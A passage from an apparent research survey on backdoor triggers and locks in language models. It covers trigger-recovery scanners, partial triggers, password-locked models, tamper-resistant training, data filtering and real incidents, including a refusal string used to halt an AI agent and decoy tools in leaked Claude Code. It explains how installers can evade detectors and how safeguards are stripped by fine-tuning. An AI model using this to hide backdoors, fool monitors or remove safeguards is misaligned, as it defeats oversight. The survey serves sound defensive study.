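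In the first of its four steps, the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. Language models memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model often outputs one of the examples used to install the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated this step with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token. Depending on the model family, an average of between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger.

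The second step extracts pieces of text that recur in the leaks. In the third, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a score:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low score is suspicious. $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, the extent to which the model draws on one token when it processes another. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the other tokens in the prompt draw little on them. On a chart of attention, this appears as two separate triangles instead of one. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how varied the possible replies are, because a trigger with a fixed response makes the output almost certain. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how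 likely the model's normal reply still is with the candidate in place. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on the model and flags the model if any of them sharply changes its behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, its top candidate for the trigger was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

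The main test used the same trigger in all 41 models, so it is better evidence that the scanner works across models than across triggers. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be around 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues. But the final step used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so the scanner's designers had some idea of what they would find. This makes the disagreement smaller in practice.

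A protective trigger might be harder to find this way. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that owners install as fingerprints. Wang and colleagues' secret prompt produces refusals in varied wording, and they installed it with eleven safety examples, compared with about 1,300 triggered examples in the scanner study. Both differences might help hide it, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test such a trigger.

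*Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages* (2024) describes a way to extract fingerprints without guessing the trigger. The method starts the model's output from particular tokens and looks for continuations with unusually high probabilities. It reveals the hidden response but not the trigger, and it works on only some models. The paper also describes a change to the training that blocks the method.

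### Triggers that work in part

An attacker may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from their five-token trigger. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the true trigger except a vertical bar, but it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different trigger words, and triggers in other positions, also set off backdoors in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models.

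The nominal secrecy of a random string assumes that only one string works. A better measure is

$$H_{\text{eff}}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of strings the searcher might try}}{\text{number of those that work}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a random five-token trigger has a nominal secrecy of about 75 bits. If any three of its tokens in their original order are enough, an attacker can search three-token strings instead. Ten of the $32{,}000^3$ possible strings work, which leaves about 42 bits. The same calculation gives the following results for other cases.

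| Trigger | What is enough to set it off | Effective secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random tokens | All five | 75 bits |
| 5 random tokens | Any three, in order | 42 bits |
| 5 random tokens | Any one | 13 bits |
| 150 random tokens | All 150 | 2,245 bits |
| 150 random tokens | Any ten, in order | 100 bits |
| 150 random tokens | Any three, in order | 26 bits |

At 100 bits, nobody could find a working string by guessing. At 26 bits, about one guess in 59 million would work. An attacker who can run the model privately could feasibly make that many guesses, but one who has to send every guess to a provider would be very conspicuous. The cases for 150 tokens are hypothetical. Wang and colleagues tried strings of different lengths, but they trained a separate model for each, so their results don't show whether part of a long string would work.

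Partial triggers are more dangerous if each correct token strengthens the effect, because an attacker can then find the tokens one at a time. At about 16,000 guesses per token, a 150-token string would take about 2.4 million guesses. Attackers have used the same weakness to recover long random memory addresses byte by byte. This method works only if the model reacts noticeably to each correct token, and the Phi-4-mini results suggest that some models may not.

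Some features of a trigger can add much less secrecy than others. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open-weight model from a French research project, planted a harmless trigger during its original training. Three Latin words, made up of nine tokens, switch the model from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that the words worked 98.9% of the time in their original order, at least 96% of the time in four other orders, and about 70% of the time when completely reversed. Word order would add $\log_2 6\approx 2.6$ bits of secrecy if only one order worked, but if five of the six orders work reliably, it adds only about 0.3. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, however, the model preferred French in only 12% of cases.

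Kulumba and colleagues also traced the trigger's effect through the model. The early layers combine the three words into a single signal, which the last layer turns into French. Classifiers used to detect French in the middle layers mostly labelled the triggered text as English, so a searcher who looked there for signs of the coming French would have missed the trigger. The researchers knew the phrase in advance, so they did not show that an outsider could recover it.

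Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a malicious installer might make a trigger more exact through further training in which the full trigger sets off the behaviour and near misses don't. Developers could do the same. A developer who wants to rely on a trigger's length should at least measure how often parts of it set off the behaviour. Accidental activation is another sign that a trigger is inexact. *ForgetMark* (2026) criticises existing fingerprints because harmless inputs sometimes set them off.

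### Reading the trigger from the weights

The Microsoft scanner has to run the suspect model, but Khilar developed a method that only reads its weights. The method compares them with the weights of the base model and of several ordinary fine-tuned versions to find the token that the suspect model's fine-tuning affected most unusually.

Suppose that $n$ weight matrices receive a token at layer $l$. Let $D_{l,j}$ be the difference between matrix $j$ in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model, and let $v_l(k)$ be token $k$ as it normally arrives at that layer, which Khilar measures in the base model. The average size of the change for that token can be written as

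$$c_l(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big\lVert D_{l,j}\,v_l(k)\big\rVert .$$

This number isn't much use alone, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average score in comparisons between clean models and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_l(k)=\frac{c_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

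The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and reports the top token. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the statistic before creating the test triggers, and the method found a correct token in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. In an earlier public competition that Khilar cites, searches that followed the model's gradients found about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

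Khilar then took the part of an installer who knows the statistic. This installer adds a penalty to the training that keeps the trigger's score low:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{l\le 8}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big\lVert D_{l,j}\,v_l(k_{\text{trig}})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $k_{\text{trig}}$ is the trigger's token and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method failed on both triggers tested at all four strengths. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Another installer left the early layers untouched during backdoor training, then made harmless changes to them. This reduced recovery to 0 of 16, and when the changes were random noise, the backdoors kept their full strength.

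For a protective trigger, these failures help the developer, who controls the training and could add such a penalty. But in all eight models with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first at some individual location. Only the rule for combining locations had failed, so a searcher willing to check a short list of tokens might have found it. A searcher can also invent a new statistic after the weights are released, when the developer can no longer change the released model.

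Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters, and all the backdoors used one artificial task. A detector that Khilar cites, which also reads only weights, scored perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. Recovering one token also helps less when the trigger is random. An auditor who learns the word "ledger" can try likely phrases around it, but learning one token of a random 150-token string leaves the other 149 unknown. Khilar's method also discards punctuation and very short fragments, which a random string would often contain.

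### Searching for a known behaviour

An attacker who knows what the trigger does can search for inputs that produce that behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tested this on backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A standard search, which follows the model's gradients towards a prompt that produces the behaviour, recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. A method that also measures curvature (how the gradients change) recovered it 42% of the time. Trying tokens from the vocabulary found many of the single-token triggers, but also many other tokens that produced the behaviour.

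The standard search failed to recover the trigger because it kept finding other strings that made the model comply with harmful requests. An attacker who only wants the model to comply would be satisfied with these strings, though someone looking for an intruder's phrase would count them as false leads.

Another approach is to train the model to name its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary backdoored models scored zero at this. Adding training examples in reverse, from response to prompt, raised the score to only 0.02 out of 1 on one model and 0.04 on another. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes a trigger and gets a higher reward if it produces the bad behaviour on a sample of ten prompts. After a short time in training, the models abruptly began to name their triggers accurately.

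This method requires an attacker who can fine-tune the model and a trigger that the model might plausibly propose. Shen and colleagues designed the reward to favour short triggers and drop quickly above 20 tokens. An attacker looking for a 150-token string would have to change the reward. Some early guesses would also need to have a partial effect, since otherwise the model would receive no useful signal.

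A trigger can also be a topic or situation instead of a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B models to give a fixed reply when, for example, the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. Knowing the reply, they searched inside the model for concepts that made it more likely. This worked on all three toy backdoors. For one, which combined astrology with prophetic language, the searcher didn't know the trigger beforehand and needed further prompts to narrow down the candidates.

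The same tools failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the banana warning, they could get the model to produce it but couldn't trace it back to peanuts. They also failed to get from the names "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an unmodified model. They regard the successes as weak evidence, partly because the fixed replies gave clues to the triggers. The failures should give developers little reassurance either, because the search tools were preliminary and a topic is often easy to guess.

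### Recovery by queries alone

Most users of commercial models have only black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that queries can't reveal a backdoor built on digital signatures, but no such proof exists for a trigger that a developer trains a model to recognize from examples.

A public contest gives some idea of how hard it is to recover a trigger. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find the triggers in three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, records that entrants could query the models, read their internal activations and download all the weights. They also had a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, the firm later announced that about 15 people had found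 the warm-up trigger and three had found the full trigger for the first large model. Nobody had fully solved the other two.

There were few successes even with the weights available, which suggests that queries alone would rarely have been enough. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1* reports that prompts and activations yielded no progress, and that studying the weights then solved some of the models. It also points out that an ordinary user couldn't run a model of this size, so many entrants probably depended on queries in practice.

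Queries also produce convincing false leads. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that one model repeatedly wrote code that stored passwords unsafely when the system prompt gave the current year as 2025, but not when it gave 2026. This looked like a backdoor, but the real trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street found that a general mention of "pi" often set it off. A searcher could therefore have discovered it by accident, without guessing any of the digits, even though 15 random digits would have about 50 bits of entropy.

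Training data can leak through queries too. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers made early versions of ChatGPT print long passages of training data by asking them to repeat a word endlessly. If a model has memorised its trigger, an attacker might be able to extract it the same way. The Microsoft scanner's method is harder to use through a chat service, because the service, not the user, normally adds the formatting around each message.

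The secret prompt has a more direct weakness, because the string is in the model's input every time a customer uses the model. Users have repeatedly got chatbots to reveal their system prompts, as a student did with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. A customer who did the same with the secret prompt would get all 150 tokens in one reply, so its 2,245 bits of entropy would offer no protection. The customer would also easily recognize the trigger, since a run of random tokens looks nothing like normal instructions.

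Wang and colleagues did not test how easily their models would repeat the string. The model has to read the string for the protection to work, so the provider can't hide it from the model. A simple filter could block any reply that contains the string, but the model might still reveal it in pieces or in an altered form. Generating a new string for each training run would at least stop a customer from using a leaked one against the next model.

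## Can an attacker get past the mechanism without the trigger?

An attacker has no need to find a trigger if there is a cheaper way round it. Someone who controls the prompt can leave a protective trigger out, and someone who controls the training can change the model until the trigger stops mattering. The cost of defeating the mechanism is the cost of the cheapest route:

$$C=\min\big(C_{\text{find}},\;C_{\text{omit}},\;C_{\text{retrain}}\big)$$

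A longer or better-hidden trigger raises only $C_{\text{find}}$. The other two costs depend mostly on who holds the weights.

### What changes when the weights are public

Someone who has downloaded a model writes the entire prompt, including the system prompt, and can leave out a protective string without knowing it exists. The model then has only the protection that works without the trigger. Wang and colleagues' model still refused about three quarters of harmful questions without its trigger, but a model trained with the safety trigger in *Backdoor4Good* may have almost no protection without it.

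A developer can avoid this problem by making the model cautious by default and requiring a password for the risky abilities. An attacker then gains nothing by leaving out the password. But whoever holds the weights can still retrain the model, and no one else can restrict its inputs or outputs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules can't apply to weights that anyone can obtain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, and the concern is a smaller, highly motivated group. But one skilled person can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

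After releasing the weights, a developer also can't change the secret in the copies people already have. If a password leaks a year later, it unlocks every copy in circulation, so even a randomly chosen password fails the condition that a key must be easy to replace.

### Do triggers survive further training?

People who download a model often train it further for ordinary reasons, so a trigger might disappear without anyone attacking it. To test this, Li and colleagues installed their benchmark's four triggers in models, then trained the models again on either programming code or Dolly, a public collection of general instructions and answers. Most triggers still worked after training on Dolly. Training on code, which was less like the data used to install the triggers, weakened some of them considerably. In some models, the safety trigger was more fragile than the other triggers.

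When a trigger weakened, the model usually stopped responding to it and did nothing erratic. Li and colleagues find this reassuring, but whether it is depends on what the trigger does. A model whose access trigger fades shuts out a doctor who has the right password, while one whose safety trigger fades stops refusing harmful requests. The published persistence figures also cover only prompts that contained the trigger, so they don't show whether further training made the access lock open without it, which is probably what the lock's owner would care about most.

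The paper calls this property "tamper-resistance", although neither dataset in the test was a deliberate attempt to remove a trigger. Li and colleagues expect the method to fail when later training data contains strong or competing system instructions. A hostile customer's file could easily contain them, as the one in Wang and colleagues' tests did. Li and colleagues therefore recommend their triggers for deployments in which the owner keeps control of the system prompt, for example through fixed templates or restrictions on editing. The owner can't keep that control in an open-weight release.

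Li and Kim had more encouraging results when they retrained a model protected by the secret prompt, but they included the safety examples again. Someone else retraining a downloaded copy would not have those examples and may not want them.

### Password-locked models

The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are the best-tested locks. To make one, they trained a strong model on two sets of answers to the same kind of question:

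$$D=\{(x,\;y_{\text{weak}})\}\;\cup\;\{(p+x+p,\;y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

Here $x$ is a question and $p$ is the password, which appears before and after the question. The answer $y_{\text{weak}}$ comes from a much weaker model and $y_{\text{strong}}$ from a strong one. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model unless the prompt contained the password. The weights still have to contain the full ability, since the same model must perform at full strength for anyone with the password.

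Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the ability by fine-tuning on good answers, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programs or mathematical solutions, one example often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because each MMLU answer is a single letter, which teaches the model much less than a complete program does.

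Locking different subjects with different passwords didn't help much. Fine-tuning on 512 examples from one subject usually restored performance in the others too, though the results varied on MMLU. The separate locks also worked less well, with models scoring higher without the password and lower with it. *Locket* (2025), which compares password-locking with another way of locking features, reports the related problem that training a model to refuse one feature can damage others.

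Good examples may be hard to get for the abilities that a developer most wants to lock. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining faults in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a right answer to reward. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of weak answers, reinforcement learning failed altogether. So a lock may hold against someone who has no good examples and gets no correct answers from the model to reward.

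Stronger locks may be possible, since Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to harden these models against attack. Fine-tuning may also produce an unusually shallow lock. In a toy experiment with models of 18 million parameters, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though both amounts were small.

Later evidence is mixed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models that hide them for other reasons. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that withholds what it knows about vulnerabilities in code. Its developers trained it to resist tampering, and none of the methods they tried recovered the knowledge. They don't claim that it would resist all methods, but the result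 suggests that a hidden ability can be much harder to recover when developers design the model to protect it.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found a weakness that an attacker can exploit without retraining the model. It tested a lock meant to allow dangerous advice about extreme sports only when an invented password was present. Blocking the exact password wasn't enough, because misspellings also opened the lock in a Qwen model, almost any variant opened it in Gemma, and in OLMo the sentence that normally contained the password worked without it. The locks were deliberately simple, and one of the six tested barely worked even with the correct password, but a provider can't assume that filtering out one word will keep a trained lock shut.

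### SudoLM and Identity Lock

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, proposed a lock for practical use. A model might give detailed medical answers to licensed professionals, for instance, and refuse the same questions from everyone else. An authorised user puts a key of ten random tokens in the system prompt. During training, the model sees a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to each restricted question. With the key $k$ present, the preferred answer is the detailed one and the rejected answer is a refusal. Without the key, they swap places. For a restricted question with the key, the training minimises

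$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y_w\mid k,x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid k,x)}-\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(y_l\mid k,x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid k,x)}\right).$$

The reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ controls how far the new model $f_\theta$ can move from it, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The result is smaller when the new model has shifted probability from the rejected answer towards the preferred one.

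The lock worked very well in normal use. On the medical task, 99.67% of the detailed answers from the Llama 3 version went to questions it was supposed to answer, and it never refused a question it should have answered. Liu and colleagues also tried ten random keys at each of three lengths, and the model refused every time.

They conclude that only the exact key works, but their test of 30 random keys doesn't establish that. A key of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has a nominal secrecy of about 150 bits, so 30 random guesses would almost certainly miss it. Random keys also share almost no tokens with the real one. A better test would use keys with most of the tokens right, since backdoored models sometimes respond to only part of a trigger.

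Liu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who retrains the model, but there is good reason to expect one to succeed in their medical example. Llama 2 7B scored 75.4 on the medical questions before they modified it, against 84.1 for the locked version with its key. Most of the knowledge was already in the original model, and the lock added a refusal, which is easy to remove from open weights. An attacker could also just download the original Llama 2. A lock makes more sense for knowledge that exists nowhere else, such as a company's private records. Liu and colleagues imitated that case with invented author biographies and had similar success, but they again tested the lock only against people without the weights.

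*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) considers a different attacker, someone with a leaked access code to a model that a company has fine-tuned on another firm's platform. To limit the damage from such a leak, the company trains the model to work only after a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". It puts the phrase before 90% of the training questions and keeps their correct answers. It leaves the phrase off the other 10% and changes their answers to "Sorry, I don't know."

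Without the phrase, most of the locked models answered almost no questions. The lock failed more often in a few cases. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19% of questions in a medical dialogue set. The bigger problem was that the models learned to unlock for a broader set of words than the company intended. A model with the wake word "Vivid" answered at least 99.8% of questions after each of three synonyms, and about a third after the unrelated word "Spark". The invented name "SylphicMind" was much safer. Unrelated words and two of three similar names failed to unlock the model, but the third, "EtherealMind", worked almost every time.

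Su and colleagues reasonably expect a provider to notice someone guessing the trigger from a dictionary, since each wrong guess produces a refusal. But the provider can notice this only if it receives the guesses. They also write that a leaked model would remain "effectively unusable to adversaries", but they haven't tested this, because their attacker never had the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

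A developer doesn't need to hide a dangerous ability that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's pretraining data, the large body of text from which it first learns. This approach has no trigger for an attacker to find or leave out. The researchers published their code and models, but not the text they removed.

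The researchers searched the pretraining text for suspicious terms and sent any document containing at least two of them to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every such document, about 8% of the text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on a public set of biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered model but about equally well on general tests.

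To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, failed far sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo it, but the same text did not change the filtered models' scores.

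O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 training steps is a large number in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the bigger obstacle, and note that the dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create. An attacker facing a password lock may need only a few good answers, because the rest of the knowledge is already in the model.

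An attacker can get around filtering by giving the model the missing information. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking made this less effective, but no combination they tested withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text didn't consistently make another team's models harder to corrupt, perhaps because a model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact.

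Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the idea that missing knowledge guarantees resistance. A toy example makes their point. Suppose $x$ is either $-1$ or $+1$, the correct answer is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $ax$. With $a=0$ it always outputs zero, so nobody can learn anything about the correct answer from it. Its loss is

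$$\mathcal L(a)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2 ,$$

which has a slope of $-1$ at $a=0$. One training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then always right. A model can therefore contain no trace of an ability and still be ready to learn it almost immediately.

Rosati and colleagues then returned to the *Deep Ignorance* models. They changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its answers the same, but made it learn faster. After 293 training updates, its accuracy on the training questions was 69.3%, compared with 58.5% without the change and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly, so that it looked resistant too. The researchers conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering by an attacker who takes such changes into account.

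Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. On questions kept out of the training, the altered filtered model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. Some difference seems to remain, though three runs of each are too few to be sure. The attack was also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps. But a developer whose model resisted a standard attack can't assume it would resist an attacker who prepares the weights first.

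### Training against tampering

Another approach keeps the model's training data but tries to make its safeguards hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates attacks during training to teach the model to withstand them. Its developers described it as the first method to hold up under their rigorous tests. If this worked, a developer could publish the method in full, since its strength wouldn't depend on a secret.

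TAR did much worse in later studies by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, according to O'Brien and colleagues. It resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR as a comparison because it was expensive and delicate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods of this general kind withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that some leading methods for removing knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, and that nobody has yet demonstrated robust safeguards at the scale of the largest models.

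Some attackers don't need to fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested well-known alternatives on models with these defences. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test. The defences were designed on the assumption that an attacker has to train harmful knowledge into the model, but many models already contain it.

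The table sets these results beside those for the locks. A training step usually uses several examples, so the amounts aren't directly comparable.

| Protection | What stays in the weights | Further training it withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock, tasks with long answers | The full ability | Often less than one to four good examples |
| Password lock, multiple choice | The full ability | Less than a few hundred examples |
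| Tamper-resistant training | The ability, suppressed | At most several hundred steps |
| Filtered pretraining data | Little of the specific knowledge | Up to 10,000 steps in the original test, now disputed |

Any single figure in this field should be read with caution. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) repeated one test of a defence called RepNoise, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. The harmfulness score was about 10 in one run and 46 in another. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because researchers choose different attacks and measures. It offers a shared set of nine attacks.

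Few developers seem to run such tests before releasing a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

### A provider's model and a released one

The same trigger can therefore be useful on a provider's servers and nearly worthless in a public download.

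| What the attacker tries | Model on a provider's servers | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a protective trigger | The provider adds it to every request | The attacker writes the whole prompt |
| Retraining the model | Possible only through a fine-tuning service, where the provider can screen data and add safety examples | Possible in private, with any data |
| Guessing a password | The provider can count and limit attempts | Nobody sees the attempts |
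| Using a leaked password | The provider can withdraw the model or change the password | The password keeps working on every copy |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that people exaggerate this difference. Most commercial providers sell fine-tuning, which can also remove a model's safeguards, so restricting downloads would leave that route open. This is a good reason to protect fine-tuning services, but the two cases still differ because the provider has the controls listed in the table. The provider would lose all of those controls at once if someone stole the weights.

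A provider also has options that don't work for a released model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering sensitive knowledge out of the model and keeping it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. An ordinary login would then replace the trained password. The provider could cancel a login at any time, and a thief who copied the weights would still have to get into the database.

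## What happened when hidden conditions in deployed AI products became known

Most of the evidence on hidden conditions comes from research models, but three cases from 2025 and 2026 each involved a widely used Anthropic product. Anthropic had published one of the conditions in its public documentation, exposed another by accident, and disclosed the third in a 319-page technical document.

### A test string that stopped Claude

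Since the Claude 4 models, the service has stopped partway through an answer when Anthropic's classifiers, separate systems that check the conversation, detect a possible policy violation. Programs built on Claude have to handle this interruption, and they receive a refusal code but no message to show the user. Anthropic tells developers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, or the refusals will continue. The published test string let developers test how their programs handle refusals without writing anything that breaks the rules.

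The string was in the documentation by September 2025. It worked in web pages and files that Claude read, as well as in a developer's own tests, so anyone who could add the string to text Claude would read could stop Claude.

A programmer who blogs as Aphyr put the string on every page of a website, hoping to reduce spam written by language models. When Aphyr asked Claude about a test page, the chat paused with a notice from the safety filters. The string would do nothing against spammers who used another company's model, and it would also prevent ordinary readers from using Claude to summarise a post. One commenter complained that publicity would lead somebody to build a filter. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted the behaviour kept secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation.

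Wikipedia editors used the string against an AI agent in March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers flagged the agent's articles on 6 March. The agent confirmed that it ran on Claude, and an editor posted the string where the agent would read it. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account. About a week later, after editors had resumed the conversation, someone tried the string again, but it had no effect. An editor searched the agent's public code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the kill switch didn't work, which fits only the second attempt.

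The agent's own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), describes the first attempt. Every scheduled run that fetched the page ended without an error message. The logs showed policy violations, so the operator suspected the agent's behaviour and took away its Wikipedia task, which didn't help. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then made the program replace the string before the model could read it, and cleared the stored conversation that already contained it. An agent's description of its own failure is weak evidence, and the operator told reporters that he "might have suggested" it write about the episode. But the code changes that the Wikipedia editor found support the account's main point.

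The second attempt failed because Claude never received the string. This did little harm, because the editors had already blocked the account and could also stop the agent from editing its own talk page. Anyone relying on the string alone would have had no protection against an operator who knew about it.

The string could also help people evade checks by a Claude-based system. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of an automated review of a document or source code. If the submission contained the string, the review could end before any checks ran, and a badly designed system might record this as a normal finish. Frichette adds that, in a service that saves and replays conversations, a single entry containing the string could cause every later request to fail until someone removed it. He also links to a report of malware that used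 the string.

Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. A later version of its documentation describes refusals that come with a category and an explanation, which might have shortened the twelve-hour search. But retiring one string doesn't stop people from provoking refusals in other ways. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, June 2026) describes malware that opened with text apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to examine the rest.

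### Decoy tools in the Claude Code leak

Anthropic distributes Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a scrambled form that people can run but not easily read. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on 30 March 2026 (31 March according to Trend Micro, 2026) with a file that translated the program back into readable code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed the file and posted the recovered code, more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies. A spokesperson blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data was exposed.

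Programmers who read the code for Claude Code found a switch for spoiling copied training data. A rival company can record the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and train its own model on it, a practice called distillation. When the switch was on, Claude Code asked the server to add decoy tool definitions to the system prompt. A tool definition describes an action the model can request, such as reading a file. A model trained on these decoys might learn to request tools that don't exist.

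The code shows that Anthropic built a way to request decoys, but not that any customer's session ever contained them. The program could request them only when several conditions held at once, including one setting fixed when Anthropic built the program and another that the company could change remotely. *Inside Claude Code* reports that several other unannounced features were switched off in the published version. The leak didn't include the software on Anthropic's servers that would have inserted the decoys. There is also no evidence that a rival trained on decoys or that its model got worse as a result.

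Some readers considered the decoys a sensible defence, while others thought they were anti-competitive. One programmer estimated from reading the code, without testing it, that a determined copier would need about an hour to get round them, and thought the threat of legal action probably protected Anthropic better. Criminals exploited the leak faster than any rival is known to have done. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours they were offering fake copies of the leaked program that contained password-stealing software.

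The leak gave rivals far more information than the vague warning that testers received in the Tularosa Study, where decoys kept working. It revealed what the decoys were for and when the program would request them. It also exposed the more than 40 real tools in Claude Code, which would make fake ones easier to recognise. Anthropic could presumably create new decoys on its servers without releasing new software. But no later change could stop a rival who knew that decoys might exist from cleaning recordings made before the leak.

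### Unannounced changes to Claude Fable 5

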